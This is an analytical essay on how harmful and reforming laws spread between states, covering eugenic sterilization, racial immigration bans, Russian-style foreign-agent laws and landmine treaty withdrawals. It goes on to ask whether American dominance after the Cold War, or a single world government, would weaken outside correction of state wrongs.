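Since 2007 the UN General Assembly has voted every two years on a resolution asking all countries to suspend executions. In that first year, 104 countries voted for it and 54 against. In December 2024 the result was 130 to 32. Singh (2026), in *India votes against UN resolution on death penalty moratorium*, reports a vote of 133 to 33, with 16 abstentions, on 13 November 2026. China, India, Japan, Iran and the United States were among those against. The November vote was probably a committee vote ahead of the Assembly's final decision, since ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) describes the human rights committee voting on a related resolution that day. The resolution is not binding, so a government's vote for it is weak evidence that it will change its law.

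The number of countries that have abolished the death penalty has also grown. Amnesty International counted 16 countries without the death penalty for any crime in 1977 and 113 at the end of 2025. Its fact sheet *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 145, which includes countries that keep the penalty only for exceptional crimes or no longer use it in practice. Only 17 countries are known to have executed anyone in 2025.

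Amnesty International recorded at least 2,707 executions in 2025 in the few countries that still carry them out, up 78 per cent from 1,518 in 2024 and the most it had recorded since 1981. Iran accounted for at least 2,159 of them and Saudi Arabia for at least 356. The total excludes China, which keeps its figures secret and which Amnesty believes executes thousands of people a year. A count of countries weights Iran and Iceland equally, so it can improve in a year when executions rise sharply.

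Since the start of 2025, some governments have restricted the death penalty while others have moved to expand or restore it. Vietnam ended it for eight offences, including embezzlement and taking bribes, and Gambia ended it for murder and treason. Algeria extended it to some drug crimes, as did the Maldives in a law that took effect in March 2026. Burkina Faso's government approved a draft law to restore it for treason, terrorism and spying. On 30 March 2026 Israel, which had not executed anyone since 1962, passed a law on the death penalty for terrorists. Amnesty International calls the bills that preceded that law discriminatory because they targeted Palestinians.

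## Which harmful practices spread in the same ways?

Coercion, competition, learning and emulation have each spread practices that most people now consider wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that people who promote a norm don't see it as bad. Norms of racial superiority and imperialism were powerful because some groups believed in them, and slavery depended on the approval of many people who owned no slaves. Campaigners for a harmful law can be as sincere as campaigners for a good one, and other governments have the same reasons to copy either law.

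### Coercion: the British Empire's laws against gay sex

British officials banned gay sex in the Indian Penal Code of 1860, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Colonial governments in Asia, Africa and the Pacific then used this code, or a later one from Queensland, as a model for their own. The political scientists Enze Han and Joseph O'Mahoney compared 185 countries in a 2014 article, *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality*. They found that former British colonies were much more likely than other states to have such laws, but had not been slower to repeal them than the former colonies of other European powers. England and Wales ended their ban in 1967, but India's lasted until its Supreme Court ruled against it in 2018.

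### Competition: the scramble for Africa

In 1880 European states ruled about a tenth of Africa. By 1914 they ruled nearly all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. Many of their claims were defensive, because governments that saw little value in a territory might still fear that a rival would take it and shut out their traders.

Suppose that holding a territory costs a government 2 units, and that losing it to a rival would cost 5. If the chance that a rival will take it is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the cost of holding the territory, so the government leaves it alone. At 60 per cent, the expected loss is 3 and the government claims it. Each claim makes further claims seem more likely, so every government may end up paying for colonies that none would have wanted if the others had stayed away.

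In July 1884 a German envoy raised his country's flag in Cameroon a few days before a British consul arrived to claim it. The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 required states claiming new African coastline to notify the others and establish their authority there, which gave governments another reason to hurry. In 1893 Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, described his country's policy as "pegging out claims for the future". Historians disagree about how much rivalry drove the scramble for Africa. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher thought Britain mainly wanted to protect its route to India. Rivalry explains the speed of the scramble better than it explains why Europeans thought they had a right to the land.

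Governments also copied methods of exploitation. King Leopold II of Belgium grew rich from the Congo, where his agents took hostages and killed people to make villagers collect rubber. Officials in Paris could see his profits more easily than the hostage-taking. In 1899 France divided most of its equatorial territory among forty private companies, which used similar methods. A campaign in Britain and the United States helped force Leopold to hand the Congo to the Belgian state in 1908. But when the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza found similar abuses in the French Congo in 1905, the French government kept the report on his findings secret.

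### Learning and emulation: compulsory sterilization

Eugenicists believed that low intelligence, mental illness and crime were largely hereditary, and that a state could reduce them by preventing some people from having children. The word "eugenics" came from Francis Galton, the statistician who had asked whether different peoples' customs were copies of one original.

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and some thirty American states eventually had one. In 1922 the eugenicist Harry Laughlin published a model law designed to survive court challenges. Virginia based its 1924 law on it, the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1927, and other states then copied Virginia.

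| Country | First law | People sterilized (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 (Indiana) | More than 60,000, a third of them in California |
| Denmark | 1929 | 11,000 |
| Germany | 1933 | 400,000 |
| Sweden | 1934 | 63,000 by 1975 |

The Swedish figure includes people who agreed freely, but many others consented only because officials made sterilization a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion.

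The historian Stefan Kühl documents the German borrowing in *The Nazi Connection* (1994). A favourable report on California's programme appeared in German in 1930, and German eugenicists used it as evidence that sterilization was practical and safe. An American eugenics journal approvingly noted that the German law closely resembled Laughlin's model, and Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary degree in 1936. But German eugenicists had wanted such a law for decades, so the American example probably strengthened their case without being the reason for it.

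Denmark passed its eugenic sterilisation law in 1929, four years before Nazi Germany did, so it did not copy the Nazis. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Iceland passed similar laws between 1934 and 1938. These countries often modelled their laws on one another's, but their doctors had also read the same research, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the spread was due to emulation and how much to a shared scientific fashion.

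Governments learned that courts would allow sterilization and that surgeons could perform it cheaply, but neither fact showed whether it was right. Some countries refused to follow. The British House of Commons rejected a sterilization bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89, and the Catholic Church's opposition helped keep such laws out of most of southern Europe and Latin America.

### Emulation: racial immigration bans

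In *Drawing the Global Colour Line* (2008), the historians Marilyn Lake and Henry Reynolds trace how literacy tests used for racial exclusion spread from country to country. In 1890 Mississippi introduced a literacy test to stop black citizens from voting. American politicians proposed a similar test for immigrants, and in 1897 the British colony of Natal, in southern Africa, adopted one to keep out Indians. Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, recommended Natal's law to other colonies because it did not mention race and so offended Japan and Britain's Indian subjects less. New Zealand adopted a version in 1899 and Australia in 1901. Australian officials could reject a migrant who failed to write down fifty words dictated in any European language, and they could easily choose one the migrant didn't know.

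Countries that others admired for their freedom were also a source of racist law. *Culling the Masses* (2014), by the sociologists David FitzGerald and David Cook-Martín, covers 22 countries in the Americas from 1790 to 2010. It finds that the United States led the way in selecting immigrants by race and that Latin American countries later adopted similar laws. Democracies were the first to introduce these laws, and undemocratic governments in Chile, Uruguay, Paraguay and Cuba were the first to repeal them, in the 1930s and 1940s.

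Foreign policy later helped end the bans. In 1919 Japan proposed a racial equality clause for the League of Nations. A majority of the delegates supported it, but President Wilson, as chair, ruled that the decision had to be unanimous. In 1943 the US Congress repealed its 1882 ban on Chinese immigration because China was an ally and Japanese propaganda was exploiting the ban, but it set the Chinese quota at only about 105 people a year. The United States abolished quotas based on national origin in 1965, Canada made similar changes in the same decade, and Australia followed in 1973. FitzGerald and Cook-Martín argue that the United States and Canada would not have changed their laws without pressure from the Second World War and the Cold War.

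### Copying Russia's laws

Russia passed its "foreign agent" law in July 2012, after mass protests against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. Groups that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity had to register under a label that Russians associate with spying. By 2016 at least 30 groups had closed rather than accept the label. Since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply it to people who receive no foreign money. In November 2026 the lower house of parliament voted 380 to 0 to restrict access to listed authors' books in libraries, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma approves law restricting library access to books* (2026).

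Such a law also weakens outside correction, in which a state's wrongs are checked or reversed because other independent states exist. Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern depends on local groups working with organisations abroad, and the law punishes them for doing so.

Pousadela (2025) traces the spread of these laws in a report for CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society groups. The table lists some adopters of these laws alongside adopters of laws that ban "promoting" homosexuality, usually to children.

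| Place | "Foreign agent" law | Law against "promoting" homosexuality |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | – | 2009, struck down in 2024 |
| Russia | 2012 | 2013 |
| Ukraine | January 2014, repealed the same month | – |
| Hungary | 2017, struck down in 2020 | 2021 |
| Nicaragua | 2020 | – |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2024 | 2023 |
| Georgia | 2024 | 2024 |
| Bulgaria | Parliament rejected five bills by February 2025 | 2024 |
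| Republika Srpska (part of Bosnia) | February 2025, suspended in May | – |
| El Salvador | 2025 | – |

Some of the borrowing is clear from the texts. Kyrgyzstan's foreign-agent law is almost identical to Russia's. The Bulgarian party behind the rejected bills said it had followed an American model, but Bulgarian National Television compared the texts and found that the bill closely resembled the Russian law. Russia, Kyrgyzstan and Bulgaria also all use the phrase "non-traditional" in their laws on homosexuality, and three legislatures are unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently.

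Russia's influence is less clear in other cases. Lithuania acted against promoting homosexuality before Russia had a national law on it, and Britain banned local councils from promoting it from 1988 until the early 2000s. Ethiopia restricted foreign-funded groups in 2009, drawing on a Zimbabwean bill of 2004. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's shadow over Georgia and Kyrgyzstan's foreign agent laws* argues that calling these "Russian laws" is only half true, because they result from authoritarian rule at home. Kyrgyzstan's parliament voted down a similar bill in 2016 and passed one only after President Sadyr Japarov had tightened control over the country, which supports this view. Human Rights Watch (2024) adds that such laws appear where civil society is lively. A dictatorship such as Turkmenistan has no independent groups left to label. Russia gave other rulers a text to copy and showed them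 that it worked, but they already had a motive to pass such laws.

Supporters of foreign agent laws often cite the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which Congress passed to expose Nazi propaganda. Since 1966 the act has required proof that a person acts under a foreign principal's direction or control, whereas Russia treats any foreign support as control. In March 2025 Georgia passed a second law, which its government called a word-for-word translation of the American act. Governments apparently find it useful to present repression as transparency, a norm that other states accept. Rivalry also made the Russian law harsher. After the United States made the Russian state broadcaster RT register as a foreign agent in 2017, Russia extended its law to the media.

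### The landmine ban and the states that left it

Competition can also undo a reform. By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had produced only modest limits, because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to bypass the talks and sign a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed that month, while Finnemore and Sikkink give 124. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed more than 55 million.

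The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still seems to have influenced the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that American officials felt obliged to explain why they needed mines in Korea. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States stopped producing mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, stopped using them.

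Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led several of its neighbours to reconsider the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) gives the reason as a much greater military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Finland's government followed in April. In his *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, the president said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which was not bound by the treaty. He promised that Finland would keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

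A member can leave six months after giving notice, unless it is at war by then. Human Rights Watch (2025) gives the dates of notice:

| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. In December, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. They also expressed "regret" at the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, considered this expression too weak.

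The five countries that withdrew within eight weeks all border Russia and were responding to the same war, so the close timing doesn't show that the withdrawals were a cascade. The four defence ministers also acted together, so we can't treat their decisions as separate. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), finds several causes in Finland, including political changes in Finland and the United States. It gives most weight to what Finns concluded from Ukraine about how Russia fights, which is a form of learning. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty, so governments facing the threat still had a choice.

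The moral judgement is less certain for mines than for sterilization. The governments that left regard mines as a defence against an invader who might treat their people far worse. Their critics answer that mines harm soldiers and children indiscriminately, and that any military benefit is too small to justify the harm.

In late 2026 the mine ban treaty had 162 members, after five states left and Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined. Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015 but now plans to acquire a million new ones (Overton, 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*). In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted geographical limits on American use of mines. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).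 The withdrawals from the treaty did not cause the increase, because the first took effect only in the last days of that year, and about half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria.

### Did other states help to correct these wrongs?

Foreign influence had the most effect on the immigration bans, where American officials openly gave foreign policy as a reason for repeal. It also helped to end colonial rule. The United States and the Soviet Union both criticised European empires and competed for the support of new states. In 1960 the UN General Assembly called for an end to colonialism by 89 votes to 0, with nine countries abstaining, including the United States, Britain and France. The sociologist David Strang found that colonies became more likely to gain independence after others in the same empire had done so. But people in the colonies had to organise and often fight for independence,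 and most of Africa did not gain it until more than seventy years after the Berlin Conference.

Outside correction did much less to protect people from sterilization. Germany's defeat ended its programme, and Nazi crimes discredited the word "eugenics", but American states and Scandinavian countries kept sterilizing people for decades. North Carolina carried out most of its operations after 1945. Sweden ended its programme in 1975 but began compensating victims only in 1999, after a journalist's articles caused an outcry at home and abroad.

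These cases suggest that foreign pressure helps most when the victims have a powerful government on their side. Chinese migrants had the backing of China, an ally the United States needed, and colonised peoples could seek support from the Soviet Union and newly independent states. Patients in American and Swedish institutions had no foreign government to speak for them.

Efforts to stop foreign-agent laws have had mixed results. Protesters forced Ukraine to repeal its law, and Ethiopia repealed its own in 2019 after a change of government. The EU's highest court struck down Hungary's law in 2020, but in 2023 Hungary set up an office to investigate groups it accused of serving foreign interests. EU pressure and street protests persuaded Slovakia to drop the "foreign agent" label from a 2025 law, but not the heavy reporting duties. Georgia went ahead with its law even though this effectively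 froze its bid for EU membership, and Russia ignored the European Court of Human Rights. The EU had the most influence where a government wanted what the EU offered or a court could enforce EU rules, as the external incentives model predicts.

### Counting only the reforms that won

Histories of moral reform usually start with reforms that succeeded, which makes the spread of norms look more benign than it was. If ten good norms and ten bad ones spread equally fast, and governments drop two of the good and eight of the bad over the next century, eight good norms and two bad ones will remain. A historian who studies only the remaining norms may conclude that good norms spread four times as well, but the difference arose later, when governments decided what to drop. Other states may have influenced those decisions, but so may voters, courts and scientists at home.

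An observer in 1930 might have listed sterilization and the prohibition of alcohol alongside votes for women as reforms that were spreading. Many educated people supported all three. The United States, Finland, Norway and Iceland had all tried prohibition, but it was collapsing by 1933, and few people now mention it as an example of moral progress.

Which norms win out can also shape the standards by which we judge them. People seem to adjust their views to the law they live under, as many Europeans did after the death penalty ended. If sterilization laws had lasted, more people today might think them reasonable. A fairer study would list the norms that campaigners were promoting across borders at some past date and follow all of them, including those that failed.

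It would also include what the people subject to each practice thought at the time, because their objections don't depend on which side later won. Enslaved people revolted while slavery was still legal throughout the Caribbean, and Indians in Natal petitioned against the immigration law of 1897 before other colonies copied it.

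## What happened to reform when one country dominated after the Cold War?

The Soviet-American rivalry, which had helped end colonial rule and racial immigration bans, lasted until the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. For about two decades afterwards, no country came close to the United States in military power, so these years are the closest thing we have to a test of how moral reform fares when one country dominates.

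If a dominant liberal power spreads reform, democracy and rights should have advanced in other countries while the United States led, and stalled when it weakened or lost interest. If rivalry makes states behave better, America's own conduct should have worsened once no rival could exploit its faults. Both predictions could be true, since the first is about other countries and the second is about the United States itself.

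### Waves of regime change

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky calls a sudden change in the ranking of the great powers a hegemonic shock. *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky, 2014) reports that these shocks shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after accounting for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbours. More than a dozen new European states adopted democratic institutions after the First World War. Fascism won admirers in the 1930s, when the Depression had discredited the American model and Germany was recovering. Democracy and communism both spread after 1945 because the United States and the Soviet Union had won the war, and democracy spread again after 1989.

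Gunitsky describes three ways a rising power's form of government can spread. The rising power can impose it by coercion, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in the late 1940s. It can offer inducements, as the United States did with Marshall Plan aid to Western Europe. Other countries may also emulate its success, as Europeans did after 1918, when the United States made little effort to promote democracy. None of these depends on whether the rising power treats people well, so the theory predicts that better norms will spread only when a state that holds them becomes dominant.

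The wave of 1989 fits the theory less well than earlier waves. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Gunitsky's book *Aftershocks*, Kyle Lascurettes points out that the Soviet Union outscored the United States in the mid-1980s on the book's index of national power. Most of the Soviet decline came between 1990 and 1992, after communist governments had begun to fall, so the change of governments partly caused the shift in power. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms may have caused the shock, but replies that its effects resembled those of earlier shocks.

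American dominance may also have contributed little to freeing Eastern Europe. Gorbachev's refusal to use force there might have had much the same result in a world of several great powers.

Africa is better evidence, because Western governments used their new position to press for reform there. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link aid to democracy and human rights, and African rulers could no longer turn to Moscow. Julius Nyerere, who had led Tanzania for more than twenty years, explained why a government should reform before it is forced to: "When you see your neighbor being shaved, you should wet your beard." In sub-Saharan Africa, 29 states allowed only one party by law in 1989, and none did in 1994.

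Many of these gains did not last. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, compares a democratic wave to a stock-market bubble and gives four reasons why it recedes:

- The coalition that brought down the old ruler falls apart once it has to govern.
- Other rulers learn how to survive. After Zambia's president lost an election in 1991, African leaders began advising one another on how to hold elections without losing them.
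- Success abroad makes reformers overconfident, so they attempt democracy where it has little chance.
- The great powers lose interest. Western pressure on African governments was already fading by the mid-1990s.

In the *Roundtable*, Gunitsky adds that without a rival, the United States had more freedom to act abroad after 1991 but less reason to, because it faced no threat like the one that had made it rebuild Western Europe after 1945. Rivalry can therefore make a liberal power work harder to spread its system, but it can also lead that power to protect useful dictators, as the United States often did in Africa and Latin America during the Cold War.

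### Where Western influence worked

Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, followed 35 governments that held real but unfair elections in the early 1990s. Their rulers might control television coverage, for example, or send tax inspectors to businesses that financed the opposition. By 2008 fifteen of these countries had become democracies. In ten, the ruler had fallen but the next government was no more democratic, and in the other ten the same ruler or a chosen successor was still in power. If we sort Levitsky and Way's cases by region, the differences are large:

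| Region | Became democratic | Changed rulers without democracy | Stayed authoritarian under the same rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Former Soviet Union | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Asia | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Levitsky and Way explain this by linkage, their term for the density of a country's economic, political and personal ties to the United States and the European Union. Where ties are close, abuses attract attention abroad, the opposition gains money and prestige, and more people at home stand to lose if the West isolates their country. Leverage, meaning a government's exposure to pressure such as threats to cut aid, mattered less. They conclude in *International Linkage and Democratization* that such pressure was rarely enough by itself. Where linkage was weak, the outcome depended mainly on whether the ruler had a disciplined party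 and security forces.

Countries with close ties to the West tended to have other advantages too, including, in Eastern Europe, the chance of joining the EU. But Guyana, Macedonia and Romania became democratic despite unfavorable domestic conditions, which supports the argument that linkage to the West promoted democracy. Western governments also asked for less than democracy. They often accepted any government that held a passable election, and put little pressure on China or the Middle East.

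Some of the fifteen successes have since reversed. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies Serbia and Nicaragua as autocracies that still hold elections, and Mexico as a borderline case just on the autocratic side.

### The rise and decline of democracy since 1990

The *Democracy Report* comes from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. Its index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, courts and parliaments. The size of the recent decline depends on how one averages the countries:

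| How the world average is weighted | Peak | Fall from the peak by 2025 | Last time the level was this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | Over 36% | No earlier year since 1975 |

The average democracy score weighted by economic output can fall even if no government changes. Suppose a democracy scores 0.8 and an autocracy 0.1. If the democracy has 90 per cent of their combined output, the average is 0.73. If the autocracy grows until it has 30 per cent, the average falls to 0.59. China's growth has lowered the average in this way. The average weighted by population depends heavily on India, where democracy has declined.

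Counting countries avoids both problems and also shows a reversal. Between 1990 and 2000, freedom of expression improved substantially in 52 countries and worsened in five. Between 2015 and 2025, it improved in 11 and worsened in 44. By 2025, torture had become substantially worse in 33 countries. The number of democracies fell less, from 95 in 2016 to 87 in 2025, because many countries lost some freedoms but remained democracies.

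Expert ratings may exaggerate the decline in democracy if experts have become more pessimistic, much as human-rights monitors may have become stricter. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that require less judgement, such as how often rulers lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. But a ruler can weaken the courts or the press for years before the damage shows up in these measures.

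The improvement of the 1990s fits the view that a dominant liberal power spreads reform, but the later decline is harder to reconcile with it. Measured by population, democracy peaked in 2003, when the United States was close to the height of its power, so American dominance was not enough to keep democracy spreading.

### Torture by the leading power

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tortured suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. *Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) reports that the programme held at least 119 people and that forty foreign governments actively helped it. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers wrote opinions that defined torture so narrowly that the CIA's methods would not count, and claimed that the president could override the ban on torture anyway. The government withdrew the opinions in 2004, but the torture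 continued until late 2007.

*Norm regress* (McKeown, 2007) argues that members of the Bush administration deliberately weakened the norm against torture, which the United States had once promoted, and that many Americans came to see torture as a necessary weapon. The international-relations blog post *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) notes that McKeown was extending Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, as García Iommi later did. On this view, people can turn against even a well-established norm if leaders persuade them that it endangers them.

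Schmidt and Sikkink looked for the same effect abroad. The world's average torture rating hardly changed after 2000. But the forty governments that actively helped the CIA, whose ratings had been similar to other countries' before 2001, had worse ratings afterwards. The democracies among them did not get worse. Some of the forty governments also faced insurgencies, which could explain part of the difference. Others used the American example as an excuse. Gambia's speaker of parliament defended harsh measures after an alleged coup attempt by comparing them with Guantánamo Bay, the American prison camp in Cuba.

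Most governments did not accept the American position. *Contesting the international illegitimacy of torture* finds little evidence that American power won the United States a core group of supporters. The Dutch delayed sending troops to Afghanistan for almost two and a half years because they worried about what would happen to prisoners. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping a man whom the CIA had sent to Egypt, where he was tortured. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Macedonia, Poland and other states that had helped the CIA. American institutions resisted too. Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions protected members of al-Qaeda.

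This outside correction came more from allies than from rivals. China, Iran and Cuba also condemned the United States, mainly to deflect criticism of themselves. European officials were harder to dismiss, and they controlled troops, airports and evidence that the United States wanted.

The end of the Cold War is a weak explanation for the torture programme, which began a decade after the Soviet collapse, in response to an attack. The United States had also been involved in torture while it had a rival. The CIA wrote a manual on coercive interrogation in 1963, and Latin American governments that tortured their opponents received American aid and training because they were anti-communist.

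### Treaties, race and punishment in the United States

The treaty record does not fit the rivalry view well either. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 but took forty years to ratify it. In the three years after the Soviet Union broke up, it ratified three of the main UN human-rights treaties: civil and political rights in 1992, and torture and racial discrimination in 1994. It has ratified none of the others since. It is the only UN member that has not ratified the children's rights treaty, and in 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of approving a treaty on the rights of disabled people. It has also not joined the International Criminal Court or the landmine treaty.

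If fear of Soviet propaganda helped to end segregation, we might expect racial equality to have declined after 1991. In 1988 about 44 per cent of black students in the South attended schools with a white majority, and by 2011 only about 23 per cent did. From 1991 the Supreme Court made it easier for school districts to be released from desegregation orders. But the Court had already limited desegregation in 1974, and white families had been leaving city schools for decades. The number of people in state and federal prisons, who were disproportionately black, roughly doubled between 1990 and 2009, but it had already more than doubled in the 1980s.

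Other changes went the opposite way. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it easier for workers to win discrimination cases. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on gay sex in 2003 and ended the execution of people for crimes committed as minors in 2005. Both majority opinions referred to foreign law, so other countries' example could still have some influence on American judges when no rival was exploiting the issue. This mixed record gives little support to the idea that American domestic policy became harsher because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

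### Resentment of imitation

The political thinkers Ivan Krastev and Stephen Holmes partly blame the later revolt against liberal democracy on the lack of an alternative to it. According to *Explaining Eastern Europe* (2018), people in countries leaving communism found it humiliating to copy a foreign culture they had to treat as superior, and also feared that their populations were collapsing. *The Light That Failed* (2020), The American Interest's review of their book, quotes their claim that people "need choice, even just the illusion of it".

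Emulation can weaken when only one model is left, perhaps partly because copying it starts to look like obedience. An East European who admired the West during the Cold War was defying the government, but after 1989 the same person was following instructions from Brussels. Democracy Digest's *Why democracies cannot be ‘satisfaction machines’* also summarises the arguments that the 2008 financial crisis discredited the model even in countries that came through the recession unharmed, and that three decades of being copied had made Western leaders less critical of themselves.

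The sociologist and political scientist Jan Kubik rejects the theory in *Against the Imitation Thesis*, and the region's record also counts against it. The Baltic states and the Czech Republic copied the West as closely as Hungary did, yet Nord and colleagues still rate them as liberal democracies. Polish voters removed a nationalist government in 2023, and Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026. Resentment may have helped such leaders win votes, but how much damage they did also depended on courts, electoral rules and the opposition.

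### The American retreat

In 2025 the United States stopped doing much of the work expected of a liberal leader. It withdrew from the UN Human Rights Council in February, and in November it did not attend the Universal Periodic Review of its own human-rights record. It cancelled about 83 per cent of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID, which it closed in July. It imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including UN Women and the Venice Commission, which advises governments on constitutional law.

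Other countries have not replaced the money. Britain decided to cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and Germany and France have reduced theirs. China has promised more money to some UN agencies, but it opposes scrutiny of individual governments' human-rights records, so its money is unlikely to support the same work. Other states have done better at maintaining existing norms, which costs less. For example, the UN resolution against executions still passes by large majorities despite American opposition.

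The retreat cannot have caused most of the worldwide decline in democracy, which began years earlier. The effects of the retreat may take time to appear, because a campaign group that loses its grant can often keep working for a while.

American democracy also weakened at home. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. They estimate that Congress's ability to check the president fell by a third in 2025, although elections remained largely unaffected. This happened while the United States was again competing with a powerful rival, China, so rivalry alone was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that China has so far done little to promote its own system abroad. A rival that does not claim, as the Soviet Union did, to treat people better puts less pressure on a government's conscience or reputation.

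### Why the test is imperfect

There has been only one period like this, and we can't compare it with a 1990s in which the Soviet Union survived. It was also short. Britain's campaign against the slave trade lasted sixty years, and a dominant power might take that long to change its habits after its rivals are gone.

American dominance was never complete. Russia kept its nuclear weapons, China kept its one-party state, and European allies could refuse to cooperate. The years after 1991 are therefore evidence about a world with one leading state and many independent ones, but much weaker evidence about a world in which the others could not refuse the leader.

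Economic changes could also account for some of the advance of reform in the 1990s or the decline that followed. Many African governments were nearly bankrupt before they lost their foreign backers, which would have weakened them anyway. Later, China's growth gave governments another source of loans and trade, and the 2008 financial crisis damaged the West's reputation.

The United States also had elections, independent courts and a free press. Journalists exposed its secret prisons, judges ruled against the government, and in 2008 voters elected a president who had promised to end torture. A dominant power without these institutions might have behaved much worse, and the years after 1991 offer no evidence of how far other states could have restrained such a power.

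## Would a world under a single power lose this means of correction?

After 2001 the Dutch could hold back troops over the American treatment of prisoners, and an Italian court could convict American agents, because neither country answered to Washington. In a singleton, every country would answer to the same authority. Bostrom thought this a serious drawback because "all the eggs are in one basket": if a singleton goes bad, the whole of civilisation does, whereas one bad state damages only part of it.

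Bostrom named five processes that limit the harm a failing state can do today. Other states may overtake it, or they may invade or intervene. Its people may leave, science and technology may reach it from abroad, and more successful societies may inspire its people to reform or overthrow the government. He argued that none of this would happen in a bad singleton.

### Which of the five processes would survive?

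Bostrom was writing about failures of every kind, including economic ruin, but a process that corrects poverty may do nothing about cruelty. The table applies his list to moral wrongs and, for comparison, adds a unipolar order and a singleton whose rulers mean well.

| Process | Unipolar order | Good singleton | Bad singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake the state | Yes, though the leader has a long head start | Only among regions | No |
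| Outsiders intervene | Yes, but hardly ever against the leader | The centre can intervene in a region, but nobody can intervene against the centre | No |
| People leave | Yes, if another state admits them | Only from one region to another | No |
| Foreign technology arrives | Yes | Only from other regions | No |
| Better societies set an example | Yes | Only if regions differ | Only from the past |

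Moral reform would lose least from the end of economic competition, because rivals exploit a state's weakness whether or not it is cruel. When Britain gave up the slave trade, planters in Cuba and Brazil took much of its sugar market. A single power that ended a profitable but immoral practice everywhere would have no competitor to lose business to.

Intervention also has a mixed record. Germany's defeat ended its sterilization programme, but Italy used slavery as an excuse to invade Ethiopia. A well-meaning central government could abolish a practice in every region at once, whereas Britain spent sixty years negotiating treaties and patrolling the sea to end the slave trade. But if that government did wrong, nobody would be strong enough to stop it.

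The loss of emigration would be more serious. People could still move away from a cruel governor, but not from a cruel world government. They would be worse off than Gibbon's Roman knight, who could at least try to reach Parthia. Technology matters less, since rulers have often imported foreign machines while keeping out foreign ideas.

Learning by example requires another society that does things differently. A good singleton might keep different societies inside it for this reason, as Bostrom suggested. People in a bad one could compare their lives only with the past, and their rulers would control the schools and archives through which they learn about it.

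### Why free neighbours trouble a dictator's heirs

The economist Caplan argues in a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" that freer neighbours shorten the life of totalitarian governments. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and Hitler's Reich lost a war within thirteen years. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

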